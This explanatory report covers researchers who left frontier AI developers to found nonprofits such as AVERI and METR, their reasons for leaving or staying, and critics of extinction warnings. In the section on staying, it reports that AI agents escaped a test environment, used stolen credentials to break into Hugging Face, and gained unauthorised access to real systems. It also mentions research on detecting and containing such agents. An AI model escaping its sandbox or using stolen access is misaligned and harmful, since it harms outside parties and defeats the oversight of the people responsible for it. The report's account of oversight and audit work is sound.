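# Former AI company researchers who found independent forecasting and policy nonprofits: their motives, funding and credibility

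## Who left, and what they founded

Since 2021, a small number of researchers have left the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and set up nonprofit organisations to study or test those companies' products or argue for rules. The two best-known founders came from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser there, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which advocates independent audits of AI companies. Both organisations are much smaller than the companies they write about, and much of their credibility comes from their founders' old jobs. Journalists also introduce the founders by those jobs. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) names the old employer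 in its headline but not the new organisation, as does Bloomberg's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026), about a newer group.

### Companies, shares and charities

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. Few companies have enough computing power to attempt this. Many of their researchers work on making the models more capable, while smaller teams test models before release, advise management on policy, or research alignment, the effort to keep an AI system working toward human goals and values. The six founders in the table below all worked on safety, ethics or policy at their companies. They therefore have first-hand knowledge of how a company handles risk, but may know less about how it trains its newest model.

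Frontier developers pay researchers partly in salary and partly in shares, or in units whose value follows the shares. The company promises a block of them when it hires someone, and the block vests, or becomes the employee's own, in instalments, commonly over about four years. A researcher who leaves early normally keeps what has vested and loses the rest, so the date of a resignation can matter a good deal. Google employees can easily sell vested shares because its parent company is publicly traded. Staff of a private company have to wait until the company arranges a sale or goes public. Anthropic was preparing a stock market listing in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026).

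The AI Futures Project and AVERI are both nonprofits exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts, and nobody may take profits out. Such charities may publish research, teach, and recommend policies. A forecasting group, for example, can publish a scenario in which Congress regulates AI and recommend that Congress do so. Lobbying, which means trying to get a particular bill passed or stopped, is allowed only in limited amounts. A charity that opts for the fixed-limit rule may spend on lobbying up to 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of yearly spending and smaller shares of the rest, but never more than $1 million. Charities may not support or oppose candidates for office, even those who agree with their recommendations.

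Nonprofit status does not guarantee independence from AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation is also a charity, and it controls OpenAI's business and holds a significant stake in it.

### Forecasts, tests and rules

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario forecast that gives a dated, step-by-step account of a future its authors found plausible, with claims that readers can later check. The group also produces the AI Futures Model, a quantitative model for forecasting AI capabilities, and runs tabletop exercises, in which participants take roles and play through a scenario. The group describes its later *AI 2040: Plan A* as a scenario that illustrates its recommendation to US policymakers, so scoring it as a prediction would be a mistake.

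METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) evaluates existing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It measures how well they perform tasks ranging from small code edits to AI research without human help. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50 per cent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. More recently, METR has studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. It also investigates incidents at AI companies. Earlier, it prototyped a way for developers to tie their planned safeguards to measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted similar policies.

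AVERI is a policy group that works on third-party audits, in which a body that a company does not control examines the company's safety claims. Brundage explained in *The Launch of AVERI* that the auditors would also judge a company's systems and practices against standards, and would need deep, secure access to non-public information. The institute's first large product was a paper that Brundage wrote with more than 30 researchers and governance experts, which sets out a framework of four "AI Assurance Levels". Kahn describes Level 1 as some outside testing with limited access, much like the testing that companies already commission, and Level 4 as "treaty grade", meaning strong enough to support an international agreement.

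Brundage concedes that a framework of that kind gives auditors little practical guidance. AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, a first standard from an association of evaluators, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard". A gold standard would have to specify, for example, when a company should tell auditors about its training methods and whether those conversations should happen on its premises. Brundage's colleague Sean McGregor has released BenchRisk, a method for grading the tests that companies and others use to evaluate models. AVERI plans some pilot audits but doesn't intend to become an auditing business. Brundage expects existing accounting and testing firms, or new start-ups, to do that work.

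### Six departures

| Founder | Former employer | Left | Organisation | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru | Google | 2020 | Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), December 2021 | Research on AI's harms, rooted in the communities affected |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | 2021 | Alignment Research Center (ARC), April 2021 | Theoretical research on alignment |
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI; also worked with DeepMind | By 2023 | METR, independent since December 2023 | Tests of AI agents |
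| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | 2024 | AI Futures Project, by April 2025 | *AI 2027*, *AI 2040*, AI Futures Model |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | 2024 | AVERI, co-founded 2025, launched January 2026 | Framework and standards for audits |
| Rishub Jain | Google DeepMind | 2026 | Sampura Research, August 2026 | Systems in which people and AI jointly judge AI behaviour |

Christiano's departure is the hardest to read as a protest. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017, and on 27 April 2021 he began working full-time on the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit for "intent alignment", which roughly means getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want (Christiano, 2021, *Announcing the alignment research center*). Within days, readers were asking why several people had left OpenAI at about the same time. In *AMA*, Christiano said he left largely because he wanted to do more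 conceptual and theoretical work. He declined to speak for the others, and still thought OpenAI was a good place for anyone who wanted to align the newest models in practice. ARC has stayed small, and its staff list has five full-time researchers, including Christiano. After testing models for the US government for a time, he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety and security committee in 2026, so he now helps oversee the company he left.

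METR began as ARC Evals, a testing project incubated at Christiano's centre, ARC. Barnes had worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning, and had helped OpenAI set safety targets and check code-writing models for misalignment before release, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. The project became a separate nonprofit, METR, in December 2023. It was then working with Anthropic and OpenAI, and has since also run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

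Kokotajlo worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI, and in 2021 had already written a scenario of the years 2022 to 2026. The AI Futures Project was earlier called Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc., according to its site, which does not give a founding year. Brundage worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, finally as Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, according to Brundage's website. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. Brundage's team asked whether the company and the world were prepared for it. OpenAI dissolved the team when Brundage resigned in October 2024, The Next Web reported. Brundage gave several reasons for leaving in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, and expected to do more for the world's readiness from outside the company.

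Sampura Research, the newest of the six organisations, is a technical laboratory. Its co-founder Jain joined Google DeepMind's safety team in 2023 but later left the team after colleagues argued that its research on combining human and AI oversight had little further to go. Jain continued that research in spare time, left the company in May 2026 and started Sampura with Joshua Jacob, another former Google researcher. They are building "judges" that assess whether an AI system has behaved correctly and as people intended. A judge can be a person, an AI or a mixture of the two, and Jain and Jacob expect the mixture to work best. Bloomberg presented the project as a challenge to AI companies' growing use of AI to oversee AI. This report includes Sampura because its founders came from Google and set it up as a nonprofit, although it makes no forecasts and drafts no rules.

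Gebru fits the pattern only in part. She co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021) reports that Google dismissed her after managers had asked her to retract a paper on the dangers of large text-processing models. Her Social Science Research Council biography says Google fired her for raising discrimination in the workplace, while Google said at the time that she had resigned. None of these accounts attributes her departure to fear that AI was advancing too fast. She founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to give researchers a place to work on harms to actual communities, free of large technology companies' influence. In DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she complained that people had elevated AI "to a superhuman level", which made it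 seem inevitable and beyond control. She shares the other founders' distrust of the companies but rejects much of what Kokotajlo, for one, believes about where the technology is going.

The AI Futures Project lists seven people on its site, and only Kokotajlo's entry mentions a job at a frontier developer. Thomas Larsen, lead author of *AI 2040*, came from an advocacy group and from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment. Eli Lifland came from forecasting, and ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, an American policy research institute. Having few former insiders does not seem to me to weaken the forecasts themselves, since a good forecasting record is arguably better evidence of skill than past employment at an AI company.

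 It does mean that "former insiders" is a loose description of the people who wrote *AI 2027*.

### Other roads out

Most people who leave a frontier developer in alarm do not found forecasting or policy nonprofits, and some start another company. Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the OpenAI staff who left and founded Anthropic. Fortune (2024) traced the 2020 break to a concern that OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Anthropic is now a frontier developer too, and researchers resign from it with much the same complaint. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in May 2024 and announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, the next month. The Decoder contrasts it with LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio set up as a nonprofit to shield its research from market and government pressure. LawZero also falls outside the group covered here, because Bengio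 came from a university.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay predicting AGI by about 2027, and he then started an investment fund of the same name. Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI the same spring with broadly similar expectations of rapid progress, founded a nonprofit instead.

Moving to a rival is even more common. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's long-term safety team with Sutskever, went to Anthropic in 2024 after criticising OpenAI for its attention to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). Contracts at Google DeepMind reportedly bar some researchers from joining competitors for six to twelve months (Fortune, 2025).

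Other researchers have left and spoken out without founding an organization. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 and has warned about the technology ever since. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years, called the race toward AGI "a very risky gamble" (Fortune, 2025). Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes several public exits, including that of Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon drew far more notice that September. He had worked on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and left the industry over the risk of human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public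 Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, helped by company chiefs who were themselves calling for a slowdown.

A researcher who leaves can join an existing nonprofit instead of founding one. Benton (2026) announced a move to METR in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. That option hardly existed in 2021. Its availability now may be one reason founders remain few, since a researcher who wants to test models from outside no longer has to start an organization first.

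The exact number is hard to give because no one appears to have published a count of where departing safety staff go. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. This is one former employee's estimate, and it doesn't cover where they went. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025* (2026) tracks destinations, but only among six frontier laboratories. It counts 27 publicly reported moves by researchers between January 2025 and late August 2026, 12 of them from OpenAI to Meta in 2025. Over the same twenty months, the table above adds two nonprofits, AVERI and Sampura. The comparison is rough, since Keenable includes researchers of every kind and misses unreported moves, but the difference in scale is clear. Concern about AI is much more common than founding a nonprofit, and more than 1,100 researchers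 at leading laboratories have signed a petition asking the US government to help slow AI development.

People hold three competing views on the value of the founders' choice. The founders believe that some work on AI risk needs independence from the companies. Many colleagues who stayed believe they can do more good inside. A third group, with which Gebru has much in common, believes the founders' warnings mislead the public. The three groups disagree about what the founders gave up, how well they forecast, who funds them, whether they can check companies whose cooperation they need, and what their warnings have changed.

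## Whether to leave or stay: the researchers' own arguments

Many researchers who stay at frontier developers are as worried about AI as those who leave. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied publicly that Coxon was right, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, and was not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger did not resign, and he and Coxon disagree about what someone with these beliefs should do.

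Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, though not an outlandish one in the field. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. The typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked about humanity losing control of advanced AI. Those questions had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger is more pessimistic than the matching numbers suggest.

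### Reasons for leaving

Kokotajlo left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly. He told Fortune (2024) in August that the company was "fairly close" to building AGI but not ready to handle it. He said staff faced a "chilling effect" when they tried to publish research on AGI's risks, while the communications and lobbying teams gained more say over what was fit to publish. He already had doubts before November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI quickly rehired him. Three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, which largely confirmed Kokotajlo's doubts.

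Distrust of a company's leaders is a reason to leave that company, but not necessarily the industry. Leike had complaints similar to Kokotajlo's but moved to Anthropic, so distrust of OpenAI alone does not explain why Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit.

Brundage's complaint was much milder. He thought it reasonable for a company to review what its staff publish, and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy on this. But OpenAI had become so prominent, and people scrutinized its output from so many angles, that he could no longer publish on all the subjects he cared about. Geoffrey Hinton gave a similar reason in 2023, when he said he had left Google so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering how this would affect the company.

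An employer with looser publishing rules might have resolved Brundage's complaint about publishing, but it could not have made him independent. He suspected that working closely with people at OpenAI had biased him, and he knew that outsiders often dismiss industry claims of rapid progress as hype. Independence mattered more to him than it once had. He used to argue that forecasting was not the best use of people's time, because many sensible policies do not depend on exact dates. By 2024 he thought that most policymakers would not act until they saw the situation as urgent, and that someone credible would have to explain why it was.

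Brundage had also finished much of what he went to OpenAI to do. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He had already told executives and the board where he saw gaps in the company's readiness, which left the world's readiness to work on. He still recommended working at OpenAI to most people who had the chance, but he thought policy research gained more from being done outside the company than safety and security work did. He left in large part because he judged that his own kind of work would do more good outside, so an engineer could accept his reasoning and stay.

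Coxon's objection is harder for an employer to answer. His own work on pre-training had made models more capable. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. In his resignation post, which CTech's *Gambling with our lives* covers at length, he called entering such a race "a hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch.

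Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Yet in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would do so later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. This prediction is about incentives, so it would apply even to a company with excellent leaders. If he is right, moving to a better employer would not solve the problem. Coxon had already tried that when he left OpenAI for Anthropic, partly because of Anthropic's reputation on safety.

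Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic seven months earlier. In his resignation letter, which The American Bazaar quotes, he said he had often seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions".

Joe Benton, who worked under Hubinger, published his reasons for leaving Anthropic's safety team two weeks after he left. He shares Coxon's view of the race but puts more weight on secrecy. He argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and that voters and governments will not demand restraint while they cannot see the most advanced work. He is optimistic about the technical means of holding AI progress to a chosen pace, but he sees a lack of political will and of legal protection for companies, which could face antitrust claims if they agreed among themselves to slow down. He therefore moved to METR, which he hopes will show that independent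 checks are possible.

### Reasons for staying

Joe Carlsmith makes the most thorough case for working inside an AI company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, which he wrote in 2025 when he left Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker. He is no more optimistic than the people who leave AI companies. He thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also thinks no developer, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He joined to help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's model, Claude, should think and behave.

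Carlsmith thinks the world would be worse without Anthropic. A frontier developer can do some things better than outsiders can, such as setting an example in how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of danger, and supporting suitable regulation. He thinks these benefits outweigh what Anthropic adds to the AI race, though he is less sure of this than he would like. His decision does not depend entirely on that judgment. He knows people who do good safety work at companies he considers more harmful than Anthropic, and he thinks they are right to do it.

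Some people who want to restrain AI development believe all the effort should go into restraint, and that it has to come from outside the companies. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, but argues that a pause mostly gives people time to learn how to make AI safe, and that someone has to do that work. He also takes seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI, which encourages groupthink and leaves too few of them for nonprofits and governments. He has no real answer to this complaint, and admits that his joining makes the problem slightly worse.

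Hubinger has said less about why he stays. In his reply to Coxon, he said that Anthropic "is trying its best". On the Effective Altruism Forum, he has written that he thinks Anthropic "is very good", while telling readers to bear in mind that he works there. He was comparing it with Mechanize, another AI company, and argued that Anthropic's founders started it with the explicit aim of making AI go well. Hubinger does not say that Anthropic will succeed, and its good intentions are little reason to expect that it will, though they are a reason to prefer it to a company without them.

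Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, also backed Coxon publicly, in a personal capacity. Nolan reports that Marks said companies keep building something they fear because of commercial pressure and the belief that competitors would be less responsible. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour.

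A more practical reason for safety researchers to stay is that they need the newest models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in September 2026 that making future AI safe will take more powerful AI, although he also called the race towards self-improving systems risky and favoured binding rules to slow it. Carlsmith describes the same hope less enthusiastically, writing that unless humanity is lucky, its best chance is to have AIs that fall short of superintelligence do the alignment research very quickly, while people struggle to judge whether the work is any good.

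Events in summer 2026 support a weaker version of the point. AI agents at OpenAI escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Nobody could have studied those agents at the time without access to the companies' internal systems.

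When Brundage left OpenAI in 2024, he saw no large gap between what AI could do inside the companies and what the public could use. That is harder to assume today, because OpenAI told reporters in September 2026 that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than the best it had released. On this point, the case for staying is stronger than it was when most of the founders left, at least for people who study how models behave. Access to unreleased models matters less to someone drafting an audit standard.

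This year's events give less support to the claim that a careful company at the front is better than a careless one. Anthropic says that it is acting to put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. Yet its models also broke into outside systems, and Benton thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic had no incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. If so, greater care has so far given less protection than its supporters hoped. But Carlsmith's argument relies on comparing Anthropic with a less careful company in its place, and one summer's accidents can't show how that company would have fared.

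### Whether someone worse would take the job

Benton says his former colleagues feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. The argument conflates two kinds of replacement: a rival taking the lead when a company drops out, and a new recruit taking the job when a researcher resigns.

When one of the most sought-after researchers leaves a company, the work probably does slow down for a time. Salaries offer some evidence of this. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) summarises an Axios report that pay packages for such researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars during the hiring contest of 2025, and companies do not pay such sums for people they can easily replace.

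Whether a researcher's departure is good or bad depends on the work they did. Coxon trained models to be more capable. If Anthropic could replace him easily, his leaving did little harm, and if it couldn't, he slowed down work he thinks should go slower. Hubinger's leaving would be more harmful if he were hard to replace, because a gap in his team would delay alignment research while the rest of the company carried on. Someone who accepted every premise the two men share could therefore advise Coxon to go and Hubinger to stay. The main factor this argument leaves out is influence on colleagues. Brundage, for example, saw value in people who build capabilities and use their standing to push for safety.

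It also seems unlikely that Hubinger's successor would worry much less about AI risk than he does. People tend to go into alignment research because the risk worries them, and Marks says that concern at AI developers rises with seniority. The fear of being replaced by someone less careful applies more to teams where few people are worried.

In two prominent cases at OpenAI, the company broke up a team after its leader left, rather than appointing a careless successor. Fortune (2024) reported that when Leike and Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the long-term safety team they had led and folded its work into broader research. As he left, Leike told remaining staff that he was counting on them to change the culture. Five months later Brundage resigned, and OpenAI spread most of the AGI Readiness team across other groups. Obsolete's *End of an Era* points out that this news was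 buried in his announcement. A policy colleague soon left too, citing both Brundage's departure and the loss of the team. The stayers could make more of these cases than they do, since a leader's resignation may end a whole function. But OpenAI might have closed either team anyway, and its willingness to close them when their leaders left may mean that it did not value them much.

Stanciuc sees a trap in the replacement argument when it is applied between companies. Researchers at each developer can reason that stopping would hand the lead to somebody less worried, so nobody stops, even if all of them would prefer that everyone did. Carlsmith holds that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway, and that the proper remedy is an enforceable agreement under which nobody does. Anyone who stays on these grounds therefore has good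 reason to support such an agreement, and it was consistent for staff to sign the July 2026 letter asking for ways to slow development. The argument also depends on rivals being as dangerous as people say. Coxon told Axios that he had sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing on.

Newport, a computer scientist, dismisses the dilemma in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He traces the danger to a narrow type of system: agents with hacking tools and few safeguards that run for days without supervision. The companies could stop building these at once, he argues, at almost no cost to their projected revenue. If he is right, concerned employees can press their employer to drop that one line of work instead of resigning or accepting the danger. But he gives no figures for the cost, and he does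 not believe that such agents can become superintelligent, so his remedy addresses a smaller danger than the one Hubinger has in mind. He also writes that Hubinger and Marks declared they had no interest in stopping, though neither of the posts he quotes contains such a declaration.

### Whether staff can dissent

Researchers who stay to argue from within need an employer that lets them argue. Anthropic seems to tolerate a good deal of this. Hubinger and Marks said openly that the company lacked a solution while it was preparing to go public, and they apparently faced no penalty. Before joining, Carlsmith agreed with the company that it must approve what he publishes about his own work there, but that he may otherwise write freely as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also expects subtler pressures from colleagues, being busy and owning shares, and says he would treat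 losing his ability to speak out as a strong reason to leave.

The evidence from OpenAI is more troubling and more disputed. On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and damaged "the trust essential to our work", but it did not disclose what they were accused of sharing. The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whose names the Journal's first version left out (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*).

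The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had faulted how he communicated with METR, the organisation it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) also reports Balesni's account that he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

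These accounts could both be true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing honest safety work, and a company with valuable secrets has good reason to enforce such a rule. Judging between the accounts would require knowing what the three shared, what their instructions were, and how OpenAI has treated staff who shared information just as freely for reasons unrelated to safety, none of which is public. The researchers also worry that the dismissals will discourage colleagues from speaking openly. That worry does not depend on who was right, because people who deal with outside investigators now know that they could lose their jobs over how they do it.

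Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier dispute with OpenAI is more telling in one respect, though the account comes only from him. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, after a major security incident Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo about protecting the company's secrets from foreign spies. Human resources gave him an official warning for sending it, which a duty to keep secrets from outsiders cannot explain, since the memo went to the company's own board. Before OpenAI dismissed him over a separate alleged leak, interviewers asked about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company.

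Employees can apparently voice alarm more safely than they can share information. Hubinger expressed an opinion publicly, whereas Korbak says his trouble came from dealings with an investigator. Outsiders already have many alarmed opinions but few facts, so the dissent that companies tolerate may be the less useful kind. Yet Korbak's case also supports staying, because METR needed somebody inside OpenAI to talk to.

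Researchers with scarce skills have some power over their employers. International Business Times, again following Axios, reports that they are pushing executives towards stronger safety measures and more government oversight, and that their influence extends to the companies' political strategy. This power depends on the threat to leave, which is more effective if people occasionally carry it out. Resignations like Coxon's may therefore give those who remain more influence.

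### Evidence that would settle the choice

Better records would resolve part of the disagreement. Records of who replaced the researchers who left, how long their posts stood empty and what happened to their projects would help test the replacement argument. A list of model releases that staff objections delayed or changed, alongside releases that went ahead despite objections, would show how much influence researchers who stay have. The companies hold most of this information. To test the influence of those who left, one would ask whether a company or government changed course because of something those researchers could not have published or done as employees.

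Carlsmith thinks there may come a point when Anthropic should drop out of the race unilaterally and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it gives away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He has more or less said that continuing past that point would count against his own choice. Little would then remain of the argument for having a careful developer in front.

Records of this kind would matter less to Coxon, who objects to the race itself. He wants the developers to agree on a slower pace, and thinks the Hugging Face attack has made such agreements between American companies more feasible. He wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

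## The case that the warnings mislead

Coxon and Hubinger disagree about whether to resign, but both believe that AI may soon be powerful enough to kill everyone. Many critics of the industry reject that belief, and some think that repeating it does harm even if it is true. Critics tend to combine objections to the warnings' truth, motive and effect: that AI will spread slowly, that companies profit from fear, and that fear crowds out better causes. A founder who proves he is sincere has therefore not shown that his forecast is right or that publishing it does any good.

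### Extinction as advertising

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that warnings of extinction help AI companies sell their products by implying that the technology is extraordinarily powerful. He borrows the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who uses it for criticism that feeds on hype and spreads it. On this view, insiders who warn of extinction are also telling investors that no work matters more than theirs. Serazio (2026) makes a similar point in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Gebru makes the charge against company chiefs. Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, quotes her complaint that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei are "marketing their systems as all-knowing" when they should be discussing how unreliable those systems are.

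People can advertise a product without earning anything from it, so the founders' warnings could promote AI even though neither the AI Futures Project nor AVERI has a model to sell. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) argue that "doomers" and boosters are alike, since both believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be autonomous and powerful. If they are right, Kokotajlo's scenarios could help OpenAI raise money long after he left the company.

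Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, and Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. But even if every warning came from someone with shares to sell, the warnings could still be true. A flood-insurance salesman profits from saying that the river will rise, but whether it rises depends on the rain. His motive affects only how much weight his prediction deserves as evidence. If he would predict a flood in wet and dry years alike, a householder should disregard his prediction and rely on the rainfall records, rather than conclude that the house is safe.

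The claim about effect is harder to judge, because some investors think the warnings are bad for business. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that the investor Gavin Baker complained in August 2026 that Amodei was turning the public against AI and so adding to opposition to new data centres. Seymour and Baker could both be right, since the people who buy AI services and the people who live beside data centres are different audiences. By then Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $65 billion, up from $47 billion in May. Fear has evidently not driven customers away, though these figures cannot show that it attracted them.

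Work by the founders' own organisations can also help AI companies sell shares, because some of the measurements legislators need also appeal to investors. In November METR published an assessment, commissioned by Anthropic, of how much AI was speeding up the company's progress. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, supposedly because it might help competitors. The assessment came out about two weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, in which it was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

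Some of Coxon's critics made a better complaint than the charge of salesmanship. The journalist Taylor Lorenz faulted him for offering no proof of specific negligence that anyone could correct, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News noted that he had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public. Forlini largely agrees, though she still finds value in the warning. This criticism applies less to the founders. *AI 2027* put dates on its claims, so readers can check them, and Brundage wants auditors to see the kind of internal evidence that Coxon did not supply.

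Seymour also disputes the warning itself. He argues that a large language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat has. In his view, researchers who speak of a model's goal are describing a regularity in its output, and the extinction argument depends on treating that regularity as an inner cause that can produce further goals, such as avoiding shutdown. He may be right that models have no goals of their own, but they can still act dangerously without them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. These events make it much harder to dismiss dangerous AI behaviour as a sales story, but they do not show that a model can form a lasting aim against its makers, which most extinction stories require.

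### Attention to present harms

Gebru and DAIR argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes through surveillance, biased decisions and bad working conditions. She has since emphasised the environmental damage from data centres more, and discusses it in Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. The editors of *Nature* made a similar argument in 2023, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in a passage that *Big bang, low bar* examines.

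This argument is about a forecast's effects, so it would apply even if the forecast were correct. Green (2026) takes the argument furthest in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, writing about hype from the industry. He argues that the trouble with this hype is that it helps AI companies gather power and resources, spreads their products quickly and leaves the public with little say, rather than that it is inaccurate. He thinks better information would not solve this, so he recommends organised opposition.

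*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether frightening stories displace other worries. They involved 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone else saw five news headlines with their opening lines, all about AI catastrophe, all about present harms or all about benefits. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups differed in content but not tone.

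The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capability of causing it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time. The table gives the change in those ratings among people who read about catastrophe, compared with people who read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi corrected their results for the likelihood that a few of the many hypotheses they tested would look significant by chance.

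| Rating of present harms | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant (February) | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction (May) | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction (May) | +0.11, not significant |

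Only the 0.42 drop in perceived impact fits the distraction argument, and it did not appear again in the larger June sample. In June, people in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

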